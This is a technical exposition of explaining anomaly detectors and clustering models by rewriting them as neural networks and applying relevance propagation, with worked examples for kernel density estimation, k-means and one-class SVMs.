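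$$\tilde{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - u_k \rVert^2).$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower. A low density means that $x$ is unusual, but the density is a poor measure of how unusual it is, because it levels off at zero as $x$ moves away from the data. Montavon and colleagues instead measure outlierness by $o(x) = -\tfrac{1}{\gamma} \log \tilde{p}(x)$. The table compares the density with $o(x)$ for a single training point and $\gamma = 1$.

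| Distance from the training point | Density | Outlierness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100 |

Both scores rank the four points in the same order. But between distances 3 and 10, outlierness rises by 91 while the density changes by only about 0.0001, which leaves almost nothing to divide among the features. A ranking therefore does not determine which score to explain. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) make the same point about the one-class SVM, whose raw score shows which of two points is more anomalous but not how anomalous either one is. The next section covers their formal conditions for a suitable score.

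The density is still useful for explaining why a point is typical. Montavon and colleagues tried both scores on the annual spending of 440 wholesale customers in six product categories. One customer had a density of almost zero, and dividing this density among the categories revealed little. Dividing the same customer's outlierness showed that four categories accounted for nearly all of it: fresh products, milk, frozen products, and detergents and paper.

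Cluster probabilities also level off, at 1. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, therefore explain the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of belonging to the cluster divided by the probability of not belonging to it. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so a score of zero means the evidence is balanced. The clustering section derives this score.

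A score can be zero because opposing evidence cancels out, and the explanation may not show this. Another wholesale customer lay on the border between two clusters, and all six categories received a relevance of about zero. The rule in that study gives every feature a non-negative share of the score, so one category could not have received 3 and another −3.

### A comparison

An anomaly score compares a point with the training data. For clustering, the natural comparison is with the other clusters. K-means represents each cluster by its centroid, the mean of its members, and assigns a point to the nearest centroid. Explaining the assignment requires the distances to other centroids as well, because another centroid might be almost as close. Montavon and colleagues subtract the squared distance to the point's own centroid from the squared distance to the nearest competing one.

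Suppose a point at (3, 2) belongs to a cluster with its centroid at (4, 2). Two other clusters, A and B, have their centroids at (0, 2) and (4, 6).

| Competing cluster | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 − 1 = 8 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 − 1 = 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 | 16 |

The first feature explains why the point is not in A, and the second explains why it is not in B. The cluster score is 8 because A is the nearer competitor. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues found similar differences when explaining why an image of a 0 belonged to the cluster of zeros. Comparing it with the ones highlighted a vertical bar, and comparing it with the threes highlighted a stroke at the top.

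The choice of comparison also explains an unexpected result for the unusual wholesale customer. The customer spent 3 monetary units a year on fresh products, against an average of 12,000, yet fresh products contributed less to the customer's outlierness than milk or frozen products, where the spending was less extreme. The customer was assigned to a cluster with average spending of only 616 on fresh products, mainly because the customer also spent little on them. Compared with this cluster, the customer's unusual spending was on frozen products, at 15,601 against a cluster average of 1,523.

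Simple statistics for each cluster can miss this contrast. The customer's grocery spending was typical of the assigned cluster but also of other clusters, so it did little to explain the assignment.

### The units of the explanation

An explanation can assign relevance to features, training points or competing clusters. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon recommend explaining typical data by training points and anomalies by features. For example, if a model has one training point and a new point coincides with it, the density is at its peak and falls equally in every direction. No feature stands out, but the training point accounts for the score.

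The choice of training point hardly matters when explaining a distant anomaly. An anomaly at (30, 40) is 50 units from a training point at (0, 0) and 49.4 units from one at (1, 0). The second feature accounts for 64% of the squared distance in the first case and 66% in the second. An explanation in terms of features is therefore more useful than one that distinguishes between two training points at almost the same distance.

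Montavon and colleagues later found a way to explain typical points by their features as well. They approximate the density by an average of many cosine waves. Each wave has a direction in the input space, so it can pass different amounts of relevance to different features. The obvious method would give all features equal shares, whatever the point, because each bump is a product with one factor per feature, and any factor can bring the product close to zero.

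The features must also mean something to the reader. Document clustering may use vectors whose individual numbers have no clear meaning. If each document's vector is the average of its word vectors, one can obtain a score for every word by merging the averaging step with the network's first linear layer.

### Rewriting the model as a network

Once these choices are made, neuralization rewrites the trained model as a neural network without retraining it. LRP then propagates the score through the new layers. The network must preserve the model's decisions. Montavon and colleagues add that its units should respond to clear directions in the input space, so that relevance can pass to individual features.

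The network usually begins with a detection layer, which compares the input with stored points or directions, followed by one or more pooling layers, which combine the comparisons. For kernel density estimation, the two layers are

$$h_k = \lVert x - u_k \rVert^2, \qquad o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(-\gamma h_k) \right).$$

The first layer computes squared distances, and the second takes their soft minimum, so a point is anomalous only if it is far from all the training points.

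For k-means, subtracting one squared distance from another produces a linear unit. In the example above, the first feature's contribution against cluster A is $(x_1 - 0)^2 - (x_1 - 4)^2 = 8x_1 - 16$, which is 8 when $x_1 = 3$. The squared terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum, which LRP already handles.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, describe several anomaly detectors with a common scheme of feature extraction, distances and pooling, though not every detector needs all three steps. The scheme covers density estimation, autoencoders and deep one-class models. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input, and a large reconstruction error is a sign of an anomaly. A deep one-class model measures a point's distance from a centre in a learned feature space.

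Papers often call the rewritten network "functionally equivalent" to the original, but what it preserves depends on the model:

| Original model | What the network preserves |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, scored by squared error | The score itself |
| Kernel density estimation | The ranking, with the density replaced by outlierness |
| K-means | Every cluster assignment |
| Kernel k-means, which compares points through a kernel | The assignments, if the clusters are about equally spread out |
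| SVM classifier with a Gaussian kernel | The class boundary |
| K-nearest-neighbour classifier | The class boundary |

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) present the last two networks in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. They prove that the SVM's original score and the new score always have the same sign, but can differ in size. The network can therefore explain why a point falls on one side of the boundary, but not why the SVM gave it a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Many functions share the same boundary, and a later section examines whether different rewritings lead to the same explanation.

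### Why not explain the original function directly?

Gradient methods and SHAP can work without first rewriting the model as a neural network, but the shape of the original function often causes problems for them. Its gradient can be almost zero far from the data, and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel has peaks near its training points where the gradient does not point towards the class boundary. A nearest-neighbour classifier's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and changing one feature may not change its vote.

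Computing time is another reason. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while integrated gradients needs about 10 to 100 evaluations of the model. Exact Shapley values need one evaluation for every subset of features, which is over a million for 20 features.

However, the network can be much larger than the original model. Kernel k-means needs a detection unit for every pair of stored points, one from the assigned cluster and one from a competing cluster. Storing ten points per cluster therefore requires 100 units for each competing cluster, and storing a thousand requires a million. The 2021 revision of the paper by Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues recommends storing about ten points per cluster or leaving out units that barely affect the result. Bley and colleagues rearrange the sums to avoid listing the pairs, which reduces the computation for an explanation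 to about that of two evaluations of the original classifier.

Neuralization also requires deriving a network mathematically for each family of models. Its benefits may not all come from LRP, because gradient methods can also use the rewritten score. The section on kernel classifiers separates the effect of rewriting the score from the effect of LRP.

### The soft minimum and its propagation rule

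The soft minimum of the inputs $h_1, \dots, h_N$ is

$$m = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j} \exp(-\beta h_j).$$

The number $\beta$ is the stiffness. The larger it is, the closer $m$ is to the ordinary minimum.

To derive a propagation rule, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon use a Taylor expansion with a convenient reference point. Adding the same number $t$ to every input also adds $t$ to the soft minimum, so the function is linear along the line where all inputs shift equally. Subtracting $m$ from every input therefore brings the soft minimum to exactly zero, and the reference point is $\tilde{h}_j = h_j - m$. The slope with respect to input $j$ is

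$$p_j = \frac{\exp(-\beta h_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(-\beta h_{j'})},$$

which is the same everywhere on the line. The first-order term for each input is the slope times the distance from the reference point:

$$R_j = p_j\,(h_j - \tilde{h}_j) = p_j\, m.$$

The shares $p_j$ add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. If the unit receives a relevance of $R$ from a higher layer, input $j$ gets $p_j R$. The smallest input gets the largest share. For inputs of 1, 2 and 5, the rule gives these results, rounded to three decimals:

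| Input | Share at β = 1 | Relevance at β = 1 | Share at β = 3 | Relevance at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1% | 0.486 | 95.3% | 0.937 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 0.179 | 4.7% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.009 | under 0.001% | 0.000 |
| Soft minimum | | 0.673 | | 0.984 |

The density network above uses a mean instead of a sum inside the logarithm. This adds $(\log N)/\beta$ to the soft minimum but does not change the shares. The difference matters when there are many inputs. With $\beta = 1$ and a thousand inputs of 5, the sum version gives −1.9 and the mean version gives 5.

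K-means uses an ordinary minimum, and the Taylor expansion of that minimum assigns all the relevance to the smallest input. If two competing clusters are almost equally close, a tiny change in the point could switch all the relevance from one to the other. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues avoid this jump by keeping the ordinary minimum in the forward pass and using the soft shares in the backward pass. For inputs of 1, 2 and 5, the score is 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the inputs receive relevances of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

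In this case $\beta$ is chosen for the explanation, not determined by the model. The researchers suggest setting it to 1 divided by the average cluster score in the data. At $\beta = 0$ every input gets an equal share. This matches the Shapley values of the minimum when zero stands for an absent input, because removing any one of the three inputs would reduce the minimum to zero.

To propagate relevance to the features, the method treats the shares $p_j$ as constants, although they depend on the input. This approximation works best when one input dominates the pool.

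### Checking an explanation without labels

The feature-removal test can fail for anomalies because removing a feature may create a new anomaly. Suppose all the training points lie close to (5, 5) and the anomaly is at (5, 9). Its squared distance from the data is about 16. Removing the unusual second feature by setting it to zero increases this to about 25, so an explanation that correctly identified that feature would score badly on the test.

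Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon instead remove the feature's differences from the stored points. In the example, this reduces the squared distance from 16 to 0. Once they have removed every difference, the point must count as typical. With several stored points, however, no real input could have all the resulting differences at once.

For clustering, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues start with none of a data point's features and add them from most to least relevant, instead of removing them. A density model fills in the missing features with values that fit the ones already present. After each addition, they record whether the point falls in its original cluster, and they summarise the results as a score from 0 to 100.

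Neuralization with LRP scored highest on 14 of the 16 combinations of data and clustering model tested. The margins were sometimes small. On a set of wine measurements, it scored 87.2, compared with 85.9 for integrated gradients and 78.4 for a random order. Its worst result was on a deep model with 1,000 clusters, where it scored 23.4 and ranking features by their squared values scored 32.5.

These tests check whether an explanation fits the model. Researchers can also plant an anomaly in a known part of an image, or compare the explanation with defects people have marked. A mismatch may come from the model rather than the explanation, as it may when an explanation is compared with words a person marked in newsgroup posts.

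### Other routes to an explanation

Neuralization is one of several options, each with different requirements:

| Route | What it requires | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic methods | A score that one can evaluate at new inputs | Many evaluations, some on unrealistic inputs |
| Surrogate models | Examples of the original model's decisions | The surrogate may use different features |
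| Models built to be readable | A suitable choice before training | The model may miss complex patterns |
| Neuralization with LRP | Access to the model's internal parts | A separate derivation for each model family |

Model-agnostic methods are often the easiest to apply, and some are designed for unsupervised models. Crabbé and van der Schaar extend existing methods to score both features and training examples without labels. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon describe two earlier methods for anomalies. One, by Micenková and colleagues, searches for the subset of features that best separates an anomaly from the training points around it. The other, by Liu and colleagues, trains simple linear detectors to separate the anomaly from nearby groups of points and derives the explanation from their weights. Both work with any detector but need the training data when they explain a point.

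Early results on handwritten digits show that a method can also be accurate without rewriting the model as a neural network. In the 2019 version of their paper, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues found that neuralization did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient × input in a feature-removal test, but worse than integrated gradients and a simple linear approximation. The latter two methods had an advantage because they used the same reference point as the test. They were also much slower because they had to search for that point for every image.

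A surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. For example, researchers have trained decision trees to reproduce k-means assignments and then explained the trees. But a surrogate can reproduce the original model's assignments using different features. If two features always have the same value in the data, a tree can use one of them and match every decision of a clustering that uses the other. The surrogate could therefore hide a Clever Hans effect in the original model or introduce a new one.

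Neuralization sometimes needs a surrogate too. Density-based, hierarchical and spectral clustering are structured differently from k-means, so Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues propose adjusting a kernel k-means model until its boundaries match those of the original clustering. They expect this surrogate to change the decision strategy less than a general-purpose classifier would, because kernel k-means and these algorithms all rely on distances between points.

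The last option is to choose a readable model from the start. If an anomaly detector describes each feature by its own bell curve, its score is already a sum over features, apart from a constant. But it ignores relations between features, so it cannot flag an unusual combination of ordinary values. It also divides each squared difference by the feature's usual variation, which gives less weight to deviations in features that vary a lot. In a test by Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, this kind of detector responded to a digit in the part of the image that was normally blank, but gave little weight to a wrong digit in the part where the training digits varied. Its explanations were easy to compute but left out half of the anomaly. Another readable option is a clustering tree, which defines clusters by simple thresholds on features.

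## One-class support vector machines: explaining why a point is anomalous

A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) learns to detect anomalies without labels, from data that is mostly or entirely normal. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced it in 1999. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann and colleagues rewrite the trained model as a two-layer network and explain its scores with deep Taylor decomposition. They call the method One-Class DTD.

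### How the model scores a point

A kernel implicitly maps each training point $x_i$ to a vector $\Phi(x_i)$ in a space with many dimensions. Training looks for a hyperplane in that space that separates the data from the origin:

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

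The vector $w$ and the offset $\rho$ define the hyperplane, which training places as far from the origin as possible. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far point $i$ falls short of the hyperplane. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily training penalizes slack. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the boundary and roughly equals the false alarm rate. With 1,000 training points and $\nu = 0.1$, at most 100 points fall outside.

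The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to some of the training points, the support vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$:

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\, k(\lVert x - u_j \rVert).$$

The model treats $x$ as anomalous if $g(x)$ is below $\rho$. The weights $\alpha_j$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$. In the example with 1,000 points, this limit is 0.01, so the model needs at least 100 support vectors, which are the points with nonzero weight. They lie on or outside the boundary. Points well inside it have zero weight, so the model can discard them.

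The most common kernel is the Gaussian, $k = \exp(-\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. This kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so $g(x)$ does not split into a sum over features. Guido Schwenk and Sebastian Bach had already explained one-class SVMs whose kernels are sums over features. One-Class DTD extends the approach to kernels that depend only on distance.

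### Inlierness and outlierness

Kauffmann and colleagues define the conditions a score must meet to measure how typical or how anomalous a point is. The conditions must hold for every point $x$, and in both definitions $tx$ is $x$ moved outwards along a straight line from the origin.

- A measure of **inlierness** $i(x)$ lies between zero and some fixed positive number, and $i(tx)$ approaches zero as $t$ grows.
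- A measure of **outlierness** $o(x)$ is never negative, and $o(tx) / \lVert tx \rVert^q$ approaches a positive constant $c$ as $t$ grows, for some power $q \ge 1$.

With a Gaussian kernel, $g(x)$ measures inlierness. Each similarity is at most 1 and the weights sum to 1, so $g$ stays between 0 and 1, and it approaches 0 far from the data. It therefore cannot measure outlierness. A simple reversal such as $1 - g(x)$ cannot either, because it levels off at 1 as $x$ moves away from the data.

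The function $o(x) = -\log g(x)$ meets both conditions for outlierness. It is at least 0 because $g$ is at most 1. Far from the data, a point $tx$ is at a distance of about $\lVert tx \rVert$ from every support vector, so $g(tx)$ is close to $\exp(-\lVert tx \rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and $o(tx)/\lVert tx \rVert^2$ approaches $1/(2\sigma^2)$.

The definition of outlierness excludes some standard detectors. A Gaussian model with a covariance matrix learned from the data measures distance in units of each feature's usual variation, so its score grows faster in some directions than in others. Kauffmann and colleagues reject it because the learned covariance overrides the natural geometry of the input space. That is reasonable for pixels, which share a scale. But in a table with ages in years and incomes in dollars, the raw distance has no natural meaning, and adjusting for variation is often the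 reason to use such a detector. Under this definition, whoever prepares the data has to make that adjustment beforehand.

### One match is enough to be normal

Suppose a detector has stored many pictures of aeroplanes. A new picture is normal if it matches any of them, and anomalous only if it fails to match all of them. Kauffmann and colleagues derive a different network from each statement:

| Question | First layer | Second layer |
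|---|---|---|
| Is the point typical? | Similarity to each stored example | Maximum, or a soft version of it |
| Is the point anomalous? | Distance from each stored example | Minimum, or a soft version of it |

Stored templates are less practical for detecting anomalies, such as pictures without an aeroplane, than for detecting aeroplanes. The number of templates needed would grow exponentially, because there are so many ways for a picture not to show an aeroplane.

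The one-class SVM's measure of inlierness can be explained as it stands, because it already has the form of a two-layer network. The first layer computes the weighted similarities $s_j = \alpha_j k(\lVert x - u_j \rVert)$ between the input $x$ and each support vector $u_j$. The second layer adds them up, which acts as a soft maximum because the largest terms dominate the sum. A Taylor expansion with zero similarity as the reference point gives each support vector the relevance $R_j = s_j$.

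For example, suppose a model has two support vectors at (0, 0) and (1, 0), each with a weight of 0.5, and a bandwidth of 1. A point at (0.2, 0) has an inlierness of 0.85. The nearer support vector contributes 0.49 and the other contributes 0.36. Someone checking the model can then look at those two training examples.

The explanation stops before reaching the features because no feature stands out when a point lies exactly on a model's only support vector.

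The choice of support vector hardly matters for a distant anomaly, so Kauffmann and colleagues also divide the outlierness among the features.

### From outlierness to features

For a Gaussian kernel, the network is

$$h_j = \frac{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \alpha_j, \qquad o(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(-h_j).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives back $-\log g(x)$. The value $h_j$ is an effective distance. A support vector with a small weight counts as further away than it is, because $-\log \alpha_j$ is larger.

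The second layer is a soft minimum, so the propagation rule derived earlier applies. Each support vector receives $R_j = p_j\, o(x)$, where its share is

$$p_j = \frac{\alpha_j\, k(\lVert x - u_j\rVert)}{g(x)}.$$

To pass $R_j$ on, the method needs to express it in terms of the features. For every support vector, $o(x)$ equals the scaled squared distance plus $\log(p_j/\alpha_j)$, so

$$R_j = p_j \frac{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + D_j, \qquad D_j = p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

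One-Class DTD treats $p_j$ and $D_j$ as constants. Both depend on $x$, but they don't change when all the effective distances grow by the same amount, and change little when one support vector is much closer than the rest.

The relevance is now a squared distance plus a constant, and integrated gradients divides it exactly. The path runs along the straight line from $u_j$ towards $x$. At each point on this line, the slope for feature $i$ is proportional to $x_i - u_{j,i}$, and so is the distance the feature travels. Its contribution is therefore proportional to the square, $(x_i - u_{j,i})^2$. Where the path starts depends on the sign of $D_j$:

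- If $D_j$ is negative, $R_j$ falls to zero somewhere between the support vector and $x$. That is the reference point, and the features receive all of $R_j$.
- If $D_j$ is zero, the reference point is the support vector itself, and the features again receive everything.
- If $D_j$ is positive, $R_j$ never reaches zero. The method uses its lowest point, which is again the support vector, and the features receive only $R_j - D_j$.

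A single formula covers all three cases:

$$R_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{(x_i - u_{j,i})^2}{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}\; p_j\, \min\!\left(o(x),\, \frac{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

No feature can receive a negative score. Everything in the formula except the squared differences comes from the forward pass, so an explanation needs the support vectors but not the rest of the training data.

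### A worked case

Take the model above, with support vectors at (0, 0) and (1, 0), weights of 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$, and a new point $x = (3, 1)$. Its similarities to the support vectors are $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ and $e^{-2.5} = 0.0821$, so $g(x) = 0.0444$ and the outlierness is 3.114.

| Quantity | Support vector (0, 0) | Support vector (1, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from $x$ | 10 | 5 | |
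| Share $p_j$ | 0.076 | 0.924 | 1 |
| Relevance $R_j$ | 0.236 | 2.878 | 3.114 |
| Constant $D_j$ | −0.143 | 0.568 | |
| Passed to the features | 0.236 | 2.310 | 2.547 |
| … to the first feature | 0.213 | 1.848 | 2.061 |
| … to the second feature | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.486 |

The point is anomalous mainly because of its first feature. Most of the explanation comes from the nearer support vector, which differs from $x$ by 2 in the first feature and 1 in the second. Its contribution is divided between the features in proportion to their squared differences, a ratio of 4 to 1.

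The features receive 2.547 of the 3.114 units, leaving 0.568 unassigned, all of it from the support vector at (1, 0). Half the model's weight is at (0, 0), too far from $x$ to add much similarity, which makes $x$ more anomalous than its distance from (1, 0) alone would suggest. If all the weight were at (1, 0), the outlierness would be 2.5, the scaled squared distance. Moving $x$ onto (1, 0) removes the 2.5 but not the constant, so no difference between the two points can account for the constant.

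How much the unassigned part matters depends on the point and the model. At (30, 10) the outlierness is 471 and the unassigned part is only 0.69. But if a model has a thousand support vectors of equal weight and a narrow kernel, and a point lies two bandwidths from one of them and much further from all the others, its outlierness is about 8.9, of which only 2 is assigned to the features. The ranking of the features may still be useful, but their scores add up to much less than the model's output.

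The explanation also does not account for the threshold $\rho$. If both support vectors in the worked example lie on the boundary, then $\rho = 0.80$ and the model flags any point with an outlierness above 0.22. One-Class DTD explains the whole score of 3.11, not just the 2.90 by which it exceeds the threshold.

Sensitivity analysis has a more serious problem with such models. If the support vectors are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the new point is halfway between them, at (5, 0), it is far from both and has an outlierness of 12.5. A small step either way brings it closer to one support vector and further from the other, so the slope is zero and sensitivity analysis gives both features a score of zero. One-Class DTD gives all 12.5 units to the first feature.

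### The t-Student kernel

The method also covers the t-Student kernel, $k = 1/(a + \lVert x - u_j \rVert^q)$, where $a$ is a positive constant, often 1. Similarity fades much more slowly than with a Gaussian kernel. The negative logarithm would now grow only with the logarithm of the distance, which violates the definition of outlierness. Kauffmann and colleagues use $o(x) = m/g(x)$ instead, where $m$ is the number of support vectors. The network becomes

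$$h_j = \frac{a + \lVert x - u_j \rVert^q}{\alpha_j}, \qquad o(x) = \frac{m}{\sum_j 1/h_j}.$$

The second layer is the harmonic mean, another soft version of the minimum. A Taylor expansion with zero as the reference point again divides the score in proportion to each support vector's contribution to $g(x)$. The features receive the fraction $\lVert x - u_j \rVert^q / (a + \lVert x - u_j \rVert^q)$ of each support vector's relevance, and the rest is assigned to the constant $a$.

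Applied to the same two support vectors and the same point, with $q = 2$ and $a = 1$, the two kernels give these results:

| | Gaussian | t-Student |
|---|---|---|
| Outlierness | 3.11 | 15.53 |
| Share of the support vector at (0, 0) | 8% | 35% |
| Relevance of the first feature | 2.06 | 11.18 |
| Relevance of the second feature | 0.49 | 2.17 |
| Unassigned | 18% | 14% |

The two outlierness scores are on different scales, so only the proportions are comparable. The more distant support vector contributes a much larger share of the score under the t-Student kernel, because its similarity has decreased less.

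### Defects in textures

Distances between whole images are often uninformative because images have so many pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore apply the model to small overlapping patches and add up their outlierness scores. The backward pass starts from each patch's score and adds up the relevance that a pixel receives from every patch containing it.

Their first experiment used four photographs of textures and aerial scenes. They trained a separate Gaussian one-class SVM on 7 by 7 pixel patches from each photograph, with $\nu = 0.1$, so relevance should mark whatever is unusual within that photograph. In a photograph of a grid, they had made a circular change too faint to see by eye. The explanation showed the edges of this change, whereas a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, did not. The explanations also did not highlight repeated patterns such as the lines of the grid, the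 lines in wood and the markings in a car park.

In another picture, the method assigned relevance to a small defect but also to some lamps, which were unusual in that picture but not faults. The method was sensitive to artefacts from resizing, so the researchers had to smooth the images as they rescaled them. The four pictures illustrate the method but don't show how often it finds defects or raises false alarms.

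### Digits with known anomalies

For a test with known answers, the researchers placed two 28-by-28-pixel images side by side. In the normal data, the left half was a handwritten digit of one class, such as a 0, from the MNIST collection, and the right half was blank. They trained a separate model for each of the ten digits and then explained three kinds of test image:

| Left half | Right half | Where relevance should fall |
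|---|---|---|
| Digit of the training class | Blank | Nowhere |
| Digit of the training class | Digit of another class | Right half |
| Digit of another class | Digit of another class | Both halves |

They compared One-Class DTD with the readable detector from the previous section, which fits a separate bell curve to every pixel. Both methods explained the first two kinds of image reliably, though they assigned a little relevance to the normal images. When both halves were wrong, One-Class DTD marked both, while the bell-curve detector marked little of the left half, where the training digits varied.

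The experiment therefore compares detectors as much as explanations. The bell-curve explanation was probably correct for its own model, which gave little weight to the left half. The result is good evidence that the one-class SVM and One-Class DTD together locate both anomalies, but it does not separate the quality of the explanation from that of the underlying model.

### Removing differences instead of pixels

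A blanked-out pixel can itself be an anomaly, so Kauffmann and colleagues used the adapted feature-removal test, which removes the differences between the point and the support vectors for a given feature. They kept these differences in a table with one row per feature and one column per support vector, and removed a feature by setting its row to zero.

In the worked case, removing the first feature's differences leaves a squared distance of 1 from each support vector, and the outlierness falls from 3.11 to 0.50. Removing the second feature's differences instead lowers it only to 2.61, so One-Class DTD ranks the features in the right order. Removing both features' differences lowers the outlierness to zero.

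No real input matches the altered table, but the researchers accept this because they want to explain a point's outlierness relative to all the support vectors at once.

They ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs. The photographs contain over 31 million patches of 7 by 7 pixels, of which they used a random 30,000 for training. They compared One-Class DTD with five other ways of ranking the pixels:

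- sensitivity analysis
- the squared difference from the nearest support vector
- the squared difference from the weighted average of the support vectors
- a Sobel filter
- a random order

Removing pixels in the order given by One-Class DTD lowered outlierness fastest with every kernel in the main comparison. The nearest support vector gave a more complete explanation than sensitivity analysis. The average did better than the last two methods on the list but was not competitive.

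The nearest-support-vector method can change its whole explanation after a tiny change in the input, like the hard minimum in k-means, whereas One-Class DTD shifts relevance gradually. This test does not measure that drawback. In additional tests with exponential kernels, which include the Gaussian, the two methods tended towards the same performance, as expected when the closest support vector dominates the soft minimum. A user who only needs a ranking of features may then lose little by choosing the simpler method.

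The adapted test also favours methods that use differences from the support vectors, because it removes the same quantities that One-Class DTD divides among the features. The ordinary test favours occlusion in a similar way. No step of the adapted test raises the outlierness, whatever the order of removal, so a poor explanation can only lower it too slowly. The results show that One-Class DTD describes the trained model well, but not that a person would find the pixels it marks unusual.

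### Rare words and missing words

The last experiment used the Detox corpus, in which up to ten people labelled each comment from Wikipedia discussions as a personal attack or not. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class SVM with $\nu = 0.3$ on comments that no annotator had labelled as an attack. They represented each comment by a binary vector showing which word stems it contained, using every stem that occurred in at least five comments. They kept common words such as "the" and did not reduce their weight.

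In one sarcastic comment, the terms with the highest relevance were the stem of "fantastic", followed by "idiot" and "mod". Words missing from the comment, above all "the", "to", "and" and "of", also received relevance, which they would not in a linear classifier.

With ones and zeros, the squared distance is simply the number of terms on which two comments differ. The researchers set $\sigma$ to 10, so $2\sigma^2 = 200$. Unless the limit $o(x)$ in the formula takes effect, a term's relevance is $1/200$ times the total share $p_j$ of the support vectors that differ from the comment on that term. Suppose comments containing "the" hold 90% of the shares, and no support vector contains a certain insult:

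| Term | Relevance if present | Relevance if absent |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| The insult | 0.0050 | 0 |

A missing "the" can therefore count almost as much as an insult. The omission does deviate from the stored comments, though a moderator would probably not care.

Every term that appears in the comment but in none of the support vectors receives exactly the same relevance, so the model cannot distinguish an insult from a surname or a technical word among these terms. In a second comment, the most relevant terms were "toilet", "gordon" and the stem of "authentic". The researchers warn against concluding that the model detected the irony of "fantastic", since it responded only to the word's rarity in neutral comments. They presented two comments as illustrations and did not measure how often the highest-ranked words were the ones that made a comment an attack.

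### Density estimation and support vector data description

Kernel density estimation has the same form as $g(x)$, except that it keeps every training point and gives each a weight of $1/N$. A one-class SVM with $\nu = 1$ reaches this solution because its $N$ weights must add up to 1 and none may exceed $1/N$. Kernel density estimation can therefore be rewritten as distances and a soft minimum in the same way. The general method, given by Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, is to apply the inverse of the kernel function to the inlierness. The inverse is a negative logarithm for a Gaussian kernel and essentially a reciprocal for a t-Student kernel.

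The propagation rule later changed. For density estimation, Montavon and colleagues pass each training point's entire relevance to the features in proportion to the squared differences. With the same shares and scale, the features in the worked case would receive 2.515 and 0.599, which add up to the full 3.114. The later rule restores conservation by assigning the features a part of the score that the earlier rule did not attribute to any of them. Both rules give similar rankings in this case, but interpreting the scores as amounts requires knowing which rule produced them.

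Stored points are also hard to explain, because a stored point's distance from itself is zero. If the point is isolated, this self-match receives nearly all the relevance, which cannot be passed on to the input features because there are no differences between the point and itself. When Montavon and colleagues explained individual wholesale customers, they left the customer being explained out of the density model. The one-class SVM has the same problem, which is worst for anomalies in the training data because they all become support vectors.

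The same researchers also applied the method to a photograph of wood with a horizontal scratch. They ran it through the image network VGG-16 and built a density model from the activations at each position in its last convolutional block. This let them propagate relevance back through the network to the pixels. The scratch contributed most to outlierness, and the regular grain most to inlierness. Units with zero activation cannot pass relevance to any pixels, so the researchers propagated only the part of the score that they could attach to active units.

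Support vector data description, a related method, encloses the data in the smallest possible sphere in the kernel's feature space and scores a point by its distance from the centre $c$. For a Gaussian kernel, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* treats it as equivalent to the one-class SVM. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - c \rVert^2 = 1 - 2g(x) + \lVert c \rVert^2.$$

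Only $g(x)$ depends on the point, so both models rank points in the same order. The squared distance from the centre also levels off as the point moves away. In the worked case, it is 1.71 at (3, 1) and never exceeds 1.80. It would therefore be a poor score to explain, even though it is a distance, and $-\log g(x)$ is again the better choice.

### Recent work

The one-class SVM is still used in practice. *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025) describes it as a way to find faulty readings, but one that requires a lot of computation on large data sets. Explanations could help an engineer decide whether a flagged reading is a faulty measurement or reflects an unusual layer of ground. However, self-matches are also likely in data cleaning, because the suspect readings may be in the training data.

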